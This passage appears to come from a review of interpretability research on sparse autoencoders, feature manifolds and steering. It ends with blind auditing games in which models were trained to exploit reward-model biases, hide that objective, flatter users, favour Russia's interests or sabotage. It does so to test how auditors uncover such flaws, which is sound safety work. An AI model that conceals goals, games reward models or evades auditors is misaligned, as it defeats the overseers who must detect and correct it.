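| Manifold | Model | How researchers found it |
|---|---|---|
| Days, months and years | GPT-2 | Clustered latents without labels, then recognized the circles |
| Character count | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Chose line breaking, found latents, then sorted them by known counts |
| Ages, days and years | Llama 3.1 8B | Named the concept and wrote sentences about it |
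| Temperature, colors and political bias | Llama 3.1 8B | Named the concept, then recovered it again without labels |
| Uncertainty in scientific text | Llama 3.1 8B | Grouped latents without labels or a named target |

Only the last row is a clear case of an undirected search of a modern model finding a manifold that nobody had named. The manifold encodes how much measurement error or imprecision a scientific passage describes, not how confident the model is in its own answers. The researchers present the search as a way to generate hypotheses, and their steering experiments cover only manifolds they had named. None of these manifolds would change a judgment about whether a model is safe.

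### Do common curves crowd out rare features?

Tiling could make a dictionary incomplete as well as hard to read. An autoencoder has a limited number of latents, so any that it uses to cover a common curve more finely are unavailable for rare features, which may be the ones an auditor most wants to find.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, worked out when this would happen. They treat training as dividing N latents among features to minimize the total loss. They assume that the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i^(1+α), so frequencies fall off quickly when α is large. They also assume that a feature's loss is proportional to 1/n^β when it has n latents. When β is small, each extra latent helps only slightly, but adding more keeps helping for longer.

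If α is smaller than β, the number of features that the autoencoder discovers grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller than α, it grows as N raised to the power (1 + β)/(1 + α). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 0.7, so an autoencoder with 1,000 times as many latents would discover only about 126 times as many features. Michaud and colleagues also simulated a case in which only the most common feature was a manifold and every other feature needed one latent. In an autoencoder with 100 million latents, most of the latents represented the manifold, so the autoencoder discovered only 3 million features.

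Whether this happens in practice depends on the shape of real manifolds. When the researchers trained small autoencoders on hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, the loss was still falling slowly after 10,000 latents, with β around 0.05. When they let the distance from the center vary as well, adding latents stopped helping at about two per dimension, because one latent for the positive half of each axis and one for the negative half are enough to cover the whole space. The second case looks more realistic, since Engels and colleagues found that the circles for days and months also vary in intensity, making the shape more like a cone.

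If thousands of latents lay along one curve, many of them would have almost identical directions. Michaud and colleagues looked for such near-duplicates in published autoencoders for the language model Gemma 2 2B and didn't find a large fraction of them. For the image classifier InceptionV1, a meaningful fraction of latents did have a very similar neighbor, although these may simply be copies. Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real autoencoders waste latents in this way. Bhalla and colleagues show experimentally that real autoencoders dilute manifolds, but not that this makes them miss rare features.

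### What curvature does to probes and steering

Behavior-first tools have this problem too, because a difference of means is a straight line between two averages. If the seven days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday is only 0.22 from the center. Its direction is halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday, but it is 0.81 from each of them, so it is not close to any day.

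A probe has a related limitation. If its direction points at Monday, its output is 1 for Monday and 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday. A threshold of 0.8 detects Mondays perfectly, but no threshold separates Tuesday from Sunday. Reading the day's position in the week takes at least two directions, and a researcher has to suspect that the days form a circle before looking for the second.

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of steering Llama 3.1 8B along straight and curved paths. They asked the model to add to days, months, letters and ages, as in "What day is four days after Monday?", and averaged the layer 28 activations for each correct answer. They then moved the activations from one average to another in 50 steps, either in a straight line or along a smooth curve through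 the averages in between.

When the researchers steered along the curve, probability moved through neighboring answers in order. Along the straight line, it tended to jump between answers that are not neighbors, and near the middle, unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any single day or month. The researchers also plotted the model's normal output probabilities as a curve and added up how far each kind of steering strayed from it along the path.

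| Concept | Deviation, straight line | Deviation, along the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Days | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

They also ran the experiment in reverse, starting with a normal sequence of output probabilities and searching for activations that would produce it. The resulting paths followed the curve more closely than a straight line did, although the match for ages was loose.

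The straight and curved paths start and end at the same averages, so a developer who only wants to replace Monday completely with Thursday loses nothing by using the straight one. The difference matters at intermediate strengths, which developers often use because strong steering can damage a model's fluency. Following the curve also requires examples of every value in between, sorted by the right answer. Wurgaft and colleagues had such examples because they knew the order of the days and months, but nobody has an equally obvious scale for deception.

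### Is the circle really continuous?

The averages for the seven days of the week lie on a circle, but researchers drew the curve that connects them. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested whether a model uses the space between neighboring days. Its main results come from Llama 3.1 8B.

They moved the activation for a day around the circle at a constant speed and measured how quickly the model's later activations and outputs changed. When they intervened in layer 2, the outputs hardly changed near each day's position on the circle and changed quickly between positions. The smooth changes that Wurgaft and colleagues saw appeared only when they intervened close to the output, where little computation remains. On this evidence, smooth steering near the output doesn't show that the model represents the concept as a continuum.

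Positions between Monday and Tuesday could still represent something, such as the time of day. Engels and colleagues suggested this after finding that "very late on Monday" lay slightly closer to Tuesday than "very early on Monday" did. Gupta and colleagues reproduced the shift, but for explicit clock times it was at most 6.3 degrees, while neighboring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Gupta and colleagues also asked the model to complete sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large push in a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours.

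When prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday" became more evenly balanced, the activations moved toward the center of the circle rather than around it, so the gap does not seem to represent doubt about which day it is. In ordinary web text, the activations formed seven clusters with little between them, once the researchers had removed the shifts that the preceding words caused for all seven days alike.

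Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle. If they are right, one latent per day is a fair description of how the model represents the week, even though Bhalla and colleagues' scheme would class it as shattering. An autoencoder that combined the days into three shared latents would be more compact but might describe the model less accurately. Days are unusually likely to form separate states because there are only seven, so we can't assume the same of temperatures or colors without a similar test. Gupta and colleagues also acknowledge that low sensitivity to small changes is an uncertain sign of a real state.

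They also cite work by Feucht and colleagues showing that a model can represent a cyclic concept as a circle without using that circle for the calculation. A plot can show a shape, but showing that the space between its points has meaning and showing that the model computes with it each require separate evidence.

### Stronger kinds of non-linearity

Circles and helices depart only partly from the linear representation hypothesis. Engels and colleagues point out that their circles are linear in one sense, since each lies in a plane and combines with other features by addition. They reject only the claim that every feature is one-dimensional. An autoencoder or several probes together can still represent a multidimensional feature.

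A feature with no flat space of its own would be a more serious challenge. Bhalla and colleagues mention one candidate, the "onion-like" representations that Csordás and colleagues described in 2024 in small recurrent networks, an older design than today's language models. Those networks stored sequences partly by scale, so items in different positions could share directions but differ greatly in size. Rotating the space or adding latents would not separate them into distinct features. None of the evidence from language models about days, colors or character counts requires a feature of this kind.

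### Does tiling lose anything?

Defenders of sparse autoencoders can reply that a tiled dictionary still contains the geometry. Bhalla and colleagues accept that if an autoencoder rebuilds activations accurately, the strengths of its latents must preserve the shape. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, ten latents were enough to follow the curve through all 150 character counts with only slight kinks. When Bhalla and colleagues compared different autoencoders trained on the same layer of Llama, individual latents matched poorly, but the positions that the autoencoders assigned along a given manifold agreed well. Autoencoders are known to vary between training runs, and some of this variation may come from dividing the same curve in different places.

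The reply holds only to the extent that the autoencoders reconstruct the activations, and many of these autoencoders left about 15% of the variation unexplained. It also applies to the dictionary as a whole, while researchers usually label latents and steer with them one at a time. A latent that covers only part of a curve gives a narrow impression of the concept, and increasing it pushes the activation off the curve.

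Gurnee and colleagues argue that an account built from separate latents can be true and still much more complicated than it needs to be. They call this a "complexity tax". They simplified their account of line breaking by working out the curve, but this took a lot of researchers' time and relied on a quantity they could name and measure. An auditor looking for something nobody has named would have to recognize that several latents were parts of one concept before knowing what the concept was.

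## Whether sparse autoencoders recover what a model uses

Researchers who start from internals often treat the latents of a sparse autoencoder as a list of the model's own features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, say that such a list would have to be complete, unique and atomic. Unique means that a second training run would produce the same list, and atomic means that no entry is a combination of simpler ones.

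Experiments since 2024 have found problems with all three properties, and researchers have also questioned whether latents are useful even when they look sensible. Defenders have replied to most of these criticisms, but the strength of each reply depends on how the dictionary will be used.

### What larger dictionaries still leave out

Leask and colleagues compared eight autoencoders for the same layer of GPT-2 small. They used the same sparsity penalty and the same 300 million tokens of text for all eight, and gave each autoencoder twice as many latents as the one before. The table shows every second size, plus the largest.

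| Latents | Squared error | Performance kept |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 2.72 | 91.5% |
| 3,072 | 1.89 | 95.5% |
| 12,288 | 1.46 | 97.1% |
| 49,152 | 1.21 | 97.8% |
| 98,304 | 1.14 | 98.0% |

The last column shows how well GPT-2 predicts text when the rebuilt activations replace the originals. A score of 0% means they do as badly as setting the activations to zero, and 100% means they do as well as the originals. With 128 times as many latents, 42% of the squared error remained, and the last doubling removed only 6% of what was left. The largest dictionaries might do better with more training text.

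Some of this error comes from features that the smaller dictionaries lack altogether. Leask and colleagues copied single latents from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. Better reconstruction meant that the latent added information the smaller dictionary lacked, while worse reconstruction meant that the information was already there and was now counted twice. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close match in the smallest, and adding latents like these tended to improve its reconstruction. One responded to the phrase "make sure". On text where that latent was active, the smallest autoencoder's error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, about twice the increase in the larger one.

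The 2% performance loss in the last column of the table is only weak evidence that a sparse autoencoder recovers what the model uses. The score is measured against zeroing a whole layer, which is a very easy baseline to beat, and it is averaged over ordinary text. An autoencoder could miss a feature that matters at one token in a million without noticeably changing the score, and an auditor may care about exactly that kind of feature.

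Nobody knows the full list of features in a real model, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made artificial activations from 3,200 features they had defined themselves. Each activation had 100 entries and mixed about 20 features. They trained four types of autoencoder on these activations, with the right number of latents and the right number active at once. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four types explained about 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

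These results give some support to the view that better architectures will help. TopK keeps a fixed number of latents active for each activation, while the closely related BatchTopK fixes only the average number across many activations. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them and BatchTopK recovered 3 out of 3,200. A small change in design can therefore make a large difference, and the reconstruction score did not reveal the failure. In the more realistic test, though, even TopK missed most of the features.

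### Latents that go silent

As a dictionary grows, a broad latent often splits into narrower ones. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes an autoencoder with one latent for words beginning with a lowercase "l" and another for words beginning with a capital "L". This kind of splitting is fairly harmless, because a researcher can find both latents and use them together.

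They also described a worse problem, which they named absorption. Suppose an assistant praises its users for many things, including their poems. The model represents praise along (1, 0) and adds (0, 1) when the praise is for a poem. An autoencoder could learn a latent for each direction, or it could learn the praise latent and a second one for "praise for a poem", pointing along (0.71, 0.71). Both dictionaries rebuild both activations exactly, so they differ only in their sparsity penalty, which in this example is 0.1 times the total strength of the active latents.

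| Reply | Activation | Separate latents | Penalty | With absorption | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise for a plan | (1, 0) | Praise at 1 | 0.10 | Praise at 1 | 0.10 |
| Praise for a poem | (1, 1) | Praise at 1, poem at 1 | 0.20 | Poem praise at 1.41 | 0.14 |

Training therefore favors absorption. The encoder can produce it by giving the praise latent the weights (1, −1), which yield 1 for the first reply and 0 for the second. A researcher who read the passages that activate this latent would label it "praise", and every passage would fit the label. But the researcher could not tell from those passages that the latent is inactive whenever the praise is for a poem.

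Chanin and colleagues produced the same effect in a simulation with four features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. They then made one feature, present in 5% of activations, occur only alongside another, present in 25%. The latent for the more common feature stopped responding whenever the rarer one was present, so it missed a fifth of the common feature's occurrences.

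Their clearest example in a language model comes from Gemma 2 2B. One latent seemed to detect words that start with "s" well, with an F1 score of 0.81. (F1 combines the share of a detector's detections that are correct with the share of real cases it catches, and 1 is perfect.) But it did not activate on the word "short", which instead activated a latent specific to that word. The "short" latent points only slightly toward "starts with s", with a cosine of 0.12, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it was also about five times as active, so it contributed about as much in that direction. Removing the "short" latent's whole contribution damaged the model's ability to name the first letter of "short", while removing everything except its "starts with s" part made little difference. The model was therefore using the "starts with s" feature, but through a latent labeled as detecting the word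 "short".

Absorption appeared in every autoencoder tested, including hundreds of published ones, and was more common in larger or sparser dictionaries. No single latent tested matched an ordinary probe at identifying first letters. Spelling is convenient to study because the right answers are known, but the mechanism isn't specific to spelling. A latent labeled "deception" could fail to activate on one common kind of deception for the same reason.

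Defenders can reply that the information is still in the dictionary, and that researchers should read several latents together. This works if researchers know which latents to combine. Chanin and colleagues found the missing cases with a probe trained on labeled words, so they needed a named concept to discover what was wrong with the unsupervised label. Newer designs try to prevent the problem. Matryoshka autoencoders, for instance, arrange their latents in a hierarchy. In an artificial test by Korznikov and colleagues, these autoencoders recovered somewhat more of the moderately common features but lost some of the most common ones.

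### Is Einstein one feature or six?

The sparsity penalty can also create latents for combinations, as in the earlier example of apologetic praise. To see how common this is, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions of the first one's latents. The first autoencoder had 49,152 latents for GPT-2, and the second was trained to rebuild each latent's direction from about four entries in a list of 2,304.

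The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into entries for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words starting with a capital "E". The latent for the Android operating system broke down into mobile phones, operating systems and, less obviously, Californian cities. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The entries in the shorter list also resembled the latents of a small autoencoder trained directly on GPT-2's activations.

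Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size gives a single correct list of features, because small dictionaries miss features and large ones contain compounds. They studied only two models and no very large dictionaries. Their experiment also shows only that the direction for Einstein shares parts with other directions, so GPT-2 might still use "Einstein" as a single unit in some computations. The parts explained only 55% of the variation in the directions.

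Their advice is to try sparse autoencoders of several sizes and keep the one that suits the task. That is reasonable for someone studying a behavior they have already chosen, because they can check which size helps, but an auditor looking for something unknown can't check this.

### Same data, different dictionary

An autoencoder's weights start at random values. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested how much the trained autoencoder depends on those values. They trained two autoencoders on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small model, using the same text in the same order. An algorithm then matched the latents of the two autoencoders one-to-one to make the pairs as similar as possible overall. They counted a latent as shared if the direction it reads and the direction it writes each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7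 with its partner's.

By this standard, the two dictionaries shared 42% of their latents. Dictionaries of 131,000 latents for the larger Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Among nine dictionaries trained for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in each one appeared in none of the other eight. Each dictionary had 32,768 latents, so roughly 100,000 latents across the nine appeared only once.

Some of these latents are interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and a description of it predicted its activity well. The latent paired with it in the other dictionary responded to fragments inside longer, often non-English words. On average, latents that recurred across runs were easier to describe, but any single run missed many interpretable latents.

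Defenders can get more stable dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with longer training, with fewer latents and with older designs that use a sparsity penalty rather than a fixed number of active latents. Earlier studies of GPT-2 had reported more than 90% overlap for smaller dictionaries of the older kind. But using fewer latents makes a dictionary less complete. Nor does stability guarantee accuracy, since TopK was less stable here than the older designs but did best at recovering the known features in the artificial test. (Curved features may account for some of the disagreement.)

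*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) states in its subtitle that an autoencoder's functional behavior does not guarantee that its features are reproducible. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as one useful way of dividing up the activations, rather than as an exhaustive list of what the model uses.

### Readable latents from random networks

Much of the early enthusiasm for autoencoders came from how readable their latents were. If a language model gets its concepts from training, an autoencoder applied to an untrained model should produce far fewer readable latents. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on the normal models and on versions with random weights, then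 scored descriptions of the latents by how well a judge could use them to recognize the tokens that activated each latent.

The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model and differed more in the smallest models. As a control, the researchers fed a trained model fresh noise in place of each word, so that the same word looked different every time it appeared. The scores in this control fell almost to chance.

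The control suggests that an autoencoder can find latents that a judge can describe correctly, such as one for "Tuesday", even in a random network that has learned nothing about language. This is possible because the network still turns the same word into similar activations whenever that word appears. Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens activated each latent. In the random models, latents usually responded to one token or a few. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect if they represented more abstract things.

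They criticize the score for treating a latent for a single word as being as good as one for a concept, but they do not conclude that autoencoders fail on trained models. The difference in variety is some evidence that autoencoders pick up what training adds.

Korznikov and colleagues ran a related test on a real language model, using an autoencoder that was partly random. In their most successful version, each latent's direction started at random and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. For one type of autoencoder, the results came close to those of normal training.

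| Test | Normal training | Directions kept near random |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept with selected latents | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact and leaving others alone | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last test might change the country that the model associates with Paris to Japan, while checking that it still thinks Parisians speak French.

These results are less damaging than they look, because directions kept "near random" can still learn a lot. A direction that must keep a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with a feature that was initially at right angles to it. When the researchers froze the directions completely, the score for changing facts fell to about 0.6. In another type of autoencoder, the share of variation explained fell from 85% to 58%. Learning the directions therefore matters, although two of the standard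 tests barely show it when the directions can move a little. The concept test was the least informative. Even with fully frozen directions, one autoencoder matched its normally trained counterpart at 0.70, probably because some of its tens of thousands of latents will track any given concept by chance.

Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how the field evaluates autoencoders, not of the method itself. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) continues this work by auditing a standard set of tests, including how much the scores vary between training runs and whether they agree with known features. If the scores are unreliable, researchers can't be sure that a newer architecture is an improvement. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) argues for transcoders as an alternative, but a higher interpretability score alone would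 not show that their latents are closer to what the model uses.

### Against simple probes

A method could have all these faults and still be useful, so several groups compared autoencoders on practical tasks with tools that need less compute. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported on detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. They tested detectors on prompts of a different kind from those in the training data. Ordinary linear probes did better than autoencoders and needed little compute. The test should have favored autoencoders, because a probe may rely on incidental features of its training examples, such as the length of a reply, whereas a latent for harmful intent ought to work on new prompts too. Partly because of this result, the team gave basic research on autoencoders a lower priority.

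Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested other conditions that they expected to favor autoencoders: very few examples, very unequal numbers of positive and negative examples, wrong labels, or test data that differed from the training data. Probes built on latents did best on some individual datasets. That could happen by luck, so the researchers also compared combinations of several detectors with and without the ones based on latents. Including the latent-based detectors brought no consistent improvement.

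Autoencoders also looked promising at first for finding misleading patterns and bad labels in datasets. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that their advantage repeatedly disappeared once the researchers worked hard on a simple alternative. The researchers had wanted autoencoders to outperform the alternatives, which makes the negative result more credible. They also suspect that reconstruction error is a poor guide to usefulness, because newer architectures had reduced it without doing correspondingly better on the researchers' tasks.

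The defenders' best reply is that this is the wrong test, since Peng and colleagues recommend autoencoders for finding unknown concepts, not for detecting known ones. People reasonably hoped that latents would make more robust detectors, but that turned out to be wrong, and the reply doesn't change it. The reply does limit what we can learn from the contests about looking for a concept that nobody has named.

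The winning probes also use the model's activations, so these results favor choosing what to look for before examining the model's internals, but are not evidence against examining them.

### Against prompts and other ways of steering

AxBench, which Wu and colleagues introduced in 2025, compares ways of making a model bring up a given concept. For example, researchers might ask the model to write a poem while steering it toward baseball. A judge then scores the reply from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including baseball. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a reply that never mentions baseball gets 0. Steering with autoencoder latents did worse than asking for the concept in the prompt or steering with a difference of means.

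*Steering LLMs?* partly rebuts this finding. Its researchers suspected that the problem was the labels, which language models had written. They instead used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their own posts with topics such as "baseball". They removed rarely used tags and latents with little apparent effect on the output. For each site, they then kept the 50 latents whose activity best matched a tag, and they chose a steering strength for each latent. In Gemma 2 9B, latents from several sites roughly matched AxBench's reference score for LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, but prompting still worked better.

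This shows that some latents have the effects that a good label predicts. The filter for effects on the output made little difference, so matching activity to tags was enough to find latents that changed the model's replies in the expected way. But the procedure starts with a dictionary and keeps the 50 concepts that the dictionary represents best, so a particular concept that a developer needs to control may not be among them.

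Better selection doesn't always raise the scores by much. *From Input to Output* (2026) selected latents based on both what activates them and how they affect the output. On 500 AxBench concepts in the smaller Gemma 2 2B, this raised the score by 23.2% on average across stricter and looser selections, but the gain was only about 0.03 points because the score without selection was 0.14 out of 2.

More interpretable autoencoders are only somewhat more likely to be better for steering. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 autoencoders, covering three language models, five architectures and six levels of sparsity. They ranked the autoencoders by how well descriptions predicted their latents' activity, and again by steering score. The rank correlation was 0.298, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical order. If we pick two of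 the autoencoders at random, the more interpretable one is also better at steering about 65% of the time. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest autoencoders, at 0.54, and there was no clear relation among the least sparse.

Wang and colleagues then selected the latents that most changed the model's confidence in its next word. This improved steering by about 52% over an earlier method that also selected latents by their output. Among the selected latents, interpretability was no longer related to steering. This is plausible because the interpretability score measures only what activates a latent. A clear label therefore gives an auditor little reason to expect that changing the latent will change the behavior the label names.

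### Explaining a single prediction

If latents were the units a model computes with, researchers should be able to link them to explain why the model predicted a particular word. A small project on GPT-2 small tried this with an existing algorithm that uses derivatives to estimate how much each latent affects later latents and the final prediction. For each of five prompts, the researchers began with the latent that most influenced the prediction.

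The most influential latent promoted the word that GPT-2 ranked most likely in only two of the five cases. One was "To be or not to be, that is the", where it promoted "question". After "Good morning starshine, the Earth says", GPT-2 predicted "hello", but the most influential latent promoted pieces of computer code. Even in the two successful cases, most of the earlier latents that contributed had no clear meaning, so the researchers could not work out why GPT-2 made the prediction.

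Five prompts in one old model are weak evidence, and the algorithm may be at fault. The researchers blamed the use of a separate autoencoder to approximate each layer, and thought Anthropic's cross-layer transcoders had succeeded because they model several layers together. If so, the result is a reason to use a better architecture, although cross-layer transcoders also gave satisfying insight into only a minority of prompts.

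### Incomplete, wrong or useless?

People who say that sparse autoencoders don't work may mean that the dictionaries are incomplete, wrong, or useless for search. The evidence for each claim is very different.

Dictionaries are incomplete, which is about as well established as anything in this field. Larger dictionaries contain features that smaller ones lack, each new training run finds sensible latents that the others missed, and in the artificial test the dictionaries lost the rare features first. Better architectures may reduce the problem, but none has solved it. So if an auditor searches a dictionary for deception and finds nothing, the model may still represent deception. Searching several dictionaries would help, but after nine runs on Pythia there was no sign that the list of latents was nearly complete.

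Dictionaries are wrong if they are meant to be the only correct list of a model's features, because two runs can share less than half of their latents. Absorption also makes many labels wrong, because the latent doesn't fire on some of the cases its label covers. But this doesn't make latents arbitrary. Gemma used the information carried by the "short" latent to answer GPT-style spelling prompts, and the latents matched to Stack Exchange tags changed the model's replies as expected. In the toy example, both dictionaries reconstruct praise for a poem perfectly. To find out which one matches the model, researchers would have to intervene and see whether the model's later layers treat praise and poems separately.

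Dictionaries may still be useful for search despite these results. The probes that beat autoencoders needed labeled examples of the target, and someone searching for an unknown flaw has none. Researchers can also tolerate unreliable latents in a search, because they can test whatever it suggests. Absorption does limited harm too, since a researcher might notice a latent for "praise for a poem" sooner than one for praise in general.

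Still, the lack of evidence against using sparse autoencoders for search doesn't show that they work for it. The comparisons with probes and prompts never included the relevant baseline, a capable language model reading transcripts from the same model.

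## Blind tests on models with planted behaviors

The hidden-goal exercise that Google DeepMind's team suggests as a proxy task is one kind of blind test. Researchers plant a flaw in a model, which is then called a model organism, and give the model to auditors. The auditors don't know what the flaw is, so they can't build a probe for it or pick the prompts that reveal it. Because the researchers do know, they can grade the auditors' reports and fairly compare auditors who use the model's internals with auditors who only talk to it. They can't make the same comparison fairly on an ordinary model, because nobody knows how many flaws an audit has missed.

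### Four teams and one hidden objective

The best-known contest of this kind comes from Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They taught Claude 3.5 Haiku false facts about reward models, which score an assistant's replies during training in place of human judges. The researchers invented 52 errors, or biases, that reward models supposedly have, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate, even when it doesn't belong, and marking down replies that suggest seeing a doctor. The model learned about all 52 from generated documents, many of which cited a fictional Oxford study. The researchers then trained it to exploit 47 of the biases, but not the other five.

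Those five biases were a test of what the model had learned. It began to exploit them too, which it would have had no reason to do if it had only picked up 47 separate habits. It also sometimes acted on a new bias it had just read about in a news article. The researchers concluded that it had acquired a general objective of doing whatever it believed reward models would score highly. They also trained it not to admit to this objective.

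Four teams then investigated the model. To win, a team had to list more than 90% of the model's biases and explain why it ended poems with a verse about the poem itself, which was one of the five held-out biases. Three teams received the model's weights and its training data, which included 4.5 million sequences of ordinary text with about 450 planted ones mixed in. The fourth team could only send the model messages.

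| Team | Access | Route to the answer | Hours | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and data | A latent active on a prompt about concerning behavior | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and data | Latents and prefilled replies, then another latent | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and data, but no sparse autoencoders | Prefilled replies and searches of the data | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Messages only | Did not find the objective | 14+ | 70+ |

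On Team 1, one researcher gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and inspected the latents that were active at the sentence's final period. After inspecting almost 200, the researcher found one about reward-model biases, and the passages that activated it were the planted documents. Most of the researcher's colleagues in California were still asleep, so the organizers put everyone who hadn't seen the solution into a second team.

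Team 2 first chatted with the model and listed its oddities. It found a latent that was active when the model abruptly changed the subject, for instance to recommend a movie, and then examined latents with similar directions. One of them led to training examples that still contained tags for hidden notes, which the organizers had meant to remove. The team began the model's replies with such a tag and let the model continue, which exposed more odd behavior. Finally, the team listed the behaviors in a single prompt, and the eighth most active latent on that prompt was about reward-model biases.

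Team 3 also wrote the beginnings of replies for the model to continue, phrased as private notes about what it should remember not to mention. Some of the continuations mentioned reward models and the Oxford study. The team was about to search the training data for those terms when it found the planted documents by searching for a fictional person's name that appeared in them. Team 4 identified fewer than 15% of the biases. Marks and colleagues believe it could have won, though, because the model would describe the Oxford study in detail to anyone who asked about it by name.

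The game is better evidence for giving auditors the training data than for giving them the model's internals. All three winning teams had the data, and Team 4, which lost, had neither the data nor the internals. The fastest team used the internals, but Team 3 had the model's weights and won without using them, by prompting the model and searching the data. We can't conclude much more from four teams of different sizes and skills.

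### Latents against a text search

After the game, the organizers checked whether Team 1 had needed a sparse autoencoder. They used a small open-source model to convert every training document into an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and looked for the documents closest in meaning to Team 1's sentence. The twentieth closest was a planted one. This search doesn't use the audited model, so it can't reveal knowledge hidden in that model. Team 1's latent may also have been matching text by topic, responding to any text about AI systems that misbehave.

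Latents had an advantage when the researchers started from an example of the odd behavior instead of a description of it. In one exchange, a user asked what wedding rings are made of, and the model included gold's atomic number because it had learned to expect reward models to favor such details. The exchange doesn't mention AI, but a latent about reward-model biases was the 18th most active out of a million. Text searches usually failed on examples like this. The researchers also checked which latents were active on the marker that opens the assistant's turn in 100 ordinary chats. Only 83 were active there more than 90% of the time, few enough that an auditor could read their labels in an afternoon, and two of them were about reward-model biases.

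This is the game's best evidence that internals can show something the text doesn't, but it isn't blind evidence. The researchers already knew the answer, and they thought of checking the marker only after they had seen the latent active there. They had also trained the autoencoder on data that included the planted documents, which stated the model's hidden objective. With a real model, there may be no such document, and then there may be no clear latent for the objective and no passage from which to label one.

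### Agents that can play more than once

A person can play this game only once, because afterward they know the answer, but a language model can start afresh each time. In July 2025, Anthropic reported that an investigator agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools won the same game in 13% of attempts. The agent tended to fixate on its first ideas, so the researchers ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the rate to 42%. They found that interpretability tools and semantic search of the training data (the search by meaning described above) were key to winning. However, they had also used this game to develop the agent, so these rates may overstate its ability.

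Another of Anthropic's agents did not use the models' internals. It held hundreds of probing conversations with each model and found 7 of 10 planted behaviors. But it produced many transcripts that might be worrying and that a person had to read.

A useful audit also has to clear benign models. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, audited five models, two of them benign. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither benign model. The saboteurs were easy to catch in one respect, because nobody had trained them to conceal their behavior.

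### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

*AuditBench* increased the number of planted flaws from one to 14, with one in each model. Some models flatter the user, defer to users who are wrong, or subtly favor Russia's interests in policy discussions. In the behavior labeled contextual optimism, a model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaves normally with everyone else.

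The researchers planted each behavior in Llama 3.3 70B by training some copies on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 generated documents that described it. They then trained every model not to confess, either by giving it evasive replies to imitate or by a stricter method that also penalized confessions. Combining 14 behaviors with two ways of planting them and two kinds of secrecy training produced 56 models.

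The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could always chat with the target, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it had one other tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them described the planted behavior. The researchers ran it 16 times on every target, for a total of 896 runs per configuration. With chat alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time.

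Three of the extra tools were other ways to get text from the model. The agent could write the start of the model's reply, have the model write the user's next message, or have it continue plain text outside any chat. These tools didn't help until the researchers added a second language model that wrote many varied inputs, ran them all, and returned the results.

| Tool | Agent writes the inputs | Second model writes the inputs |
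|---|---|---|
| Start of a reply | About 35% | 51.6% |
| User's next message | About 35% | 53.2% |
| Plain text | About 35% | 58.0% |

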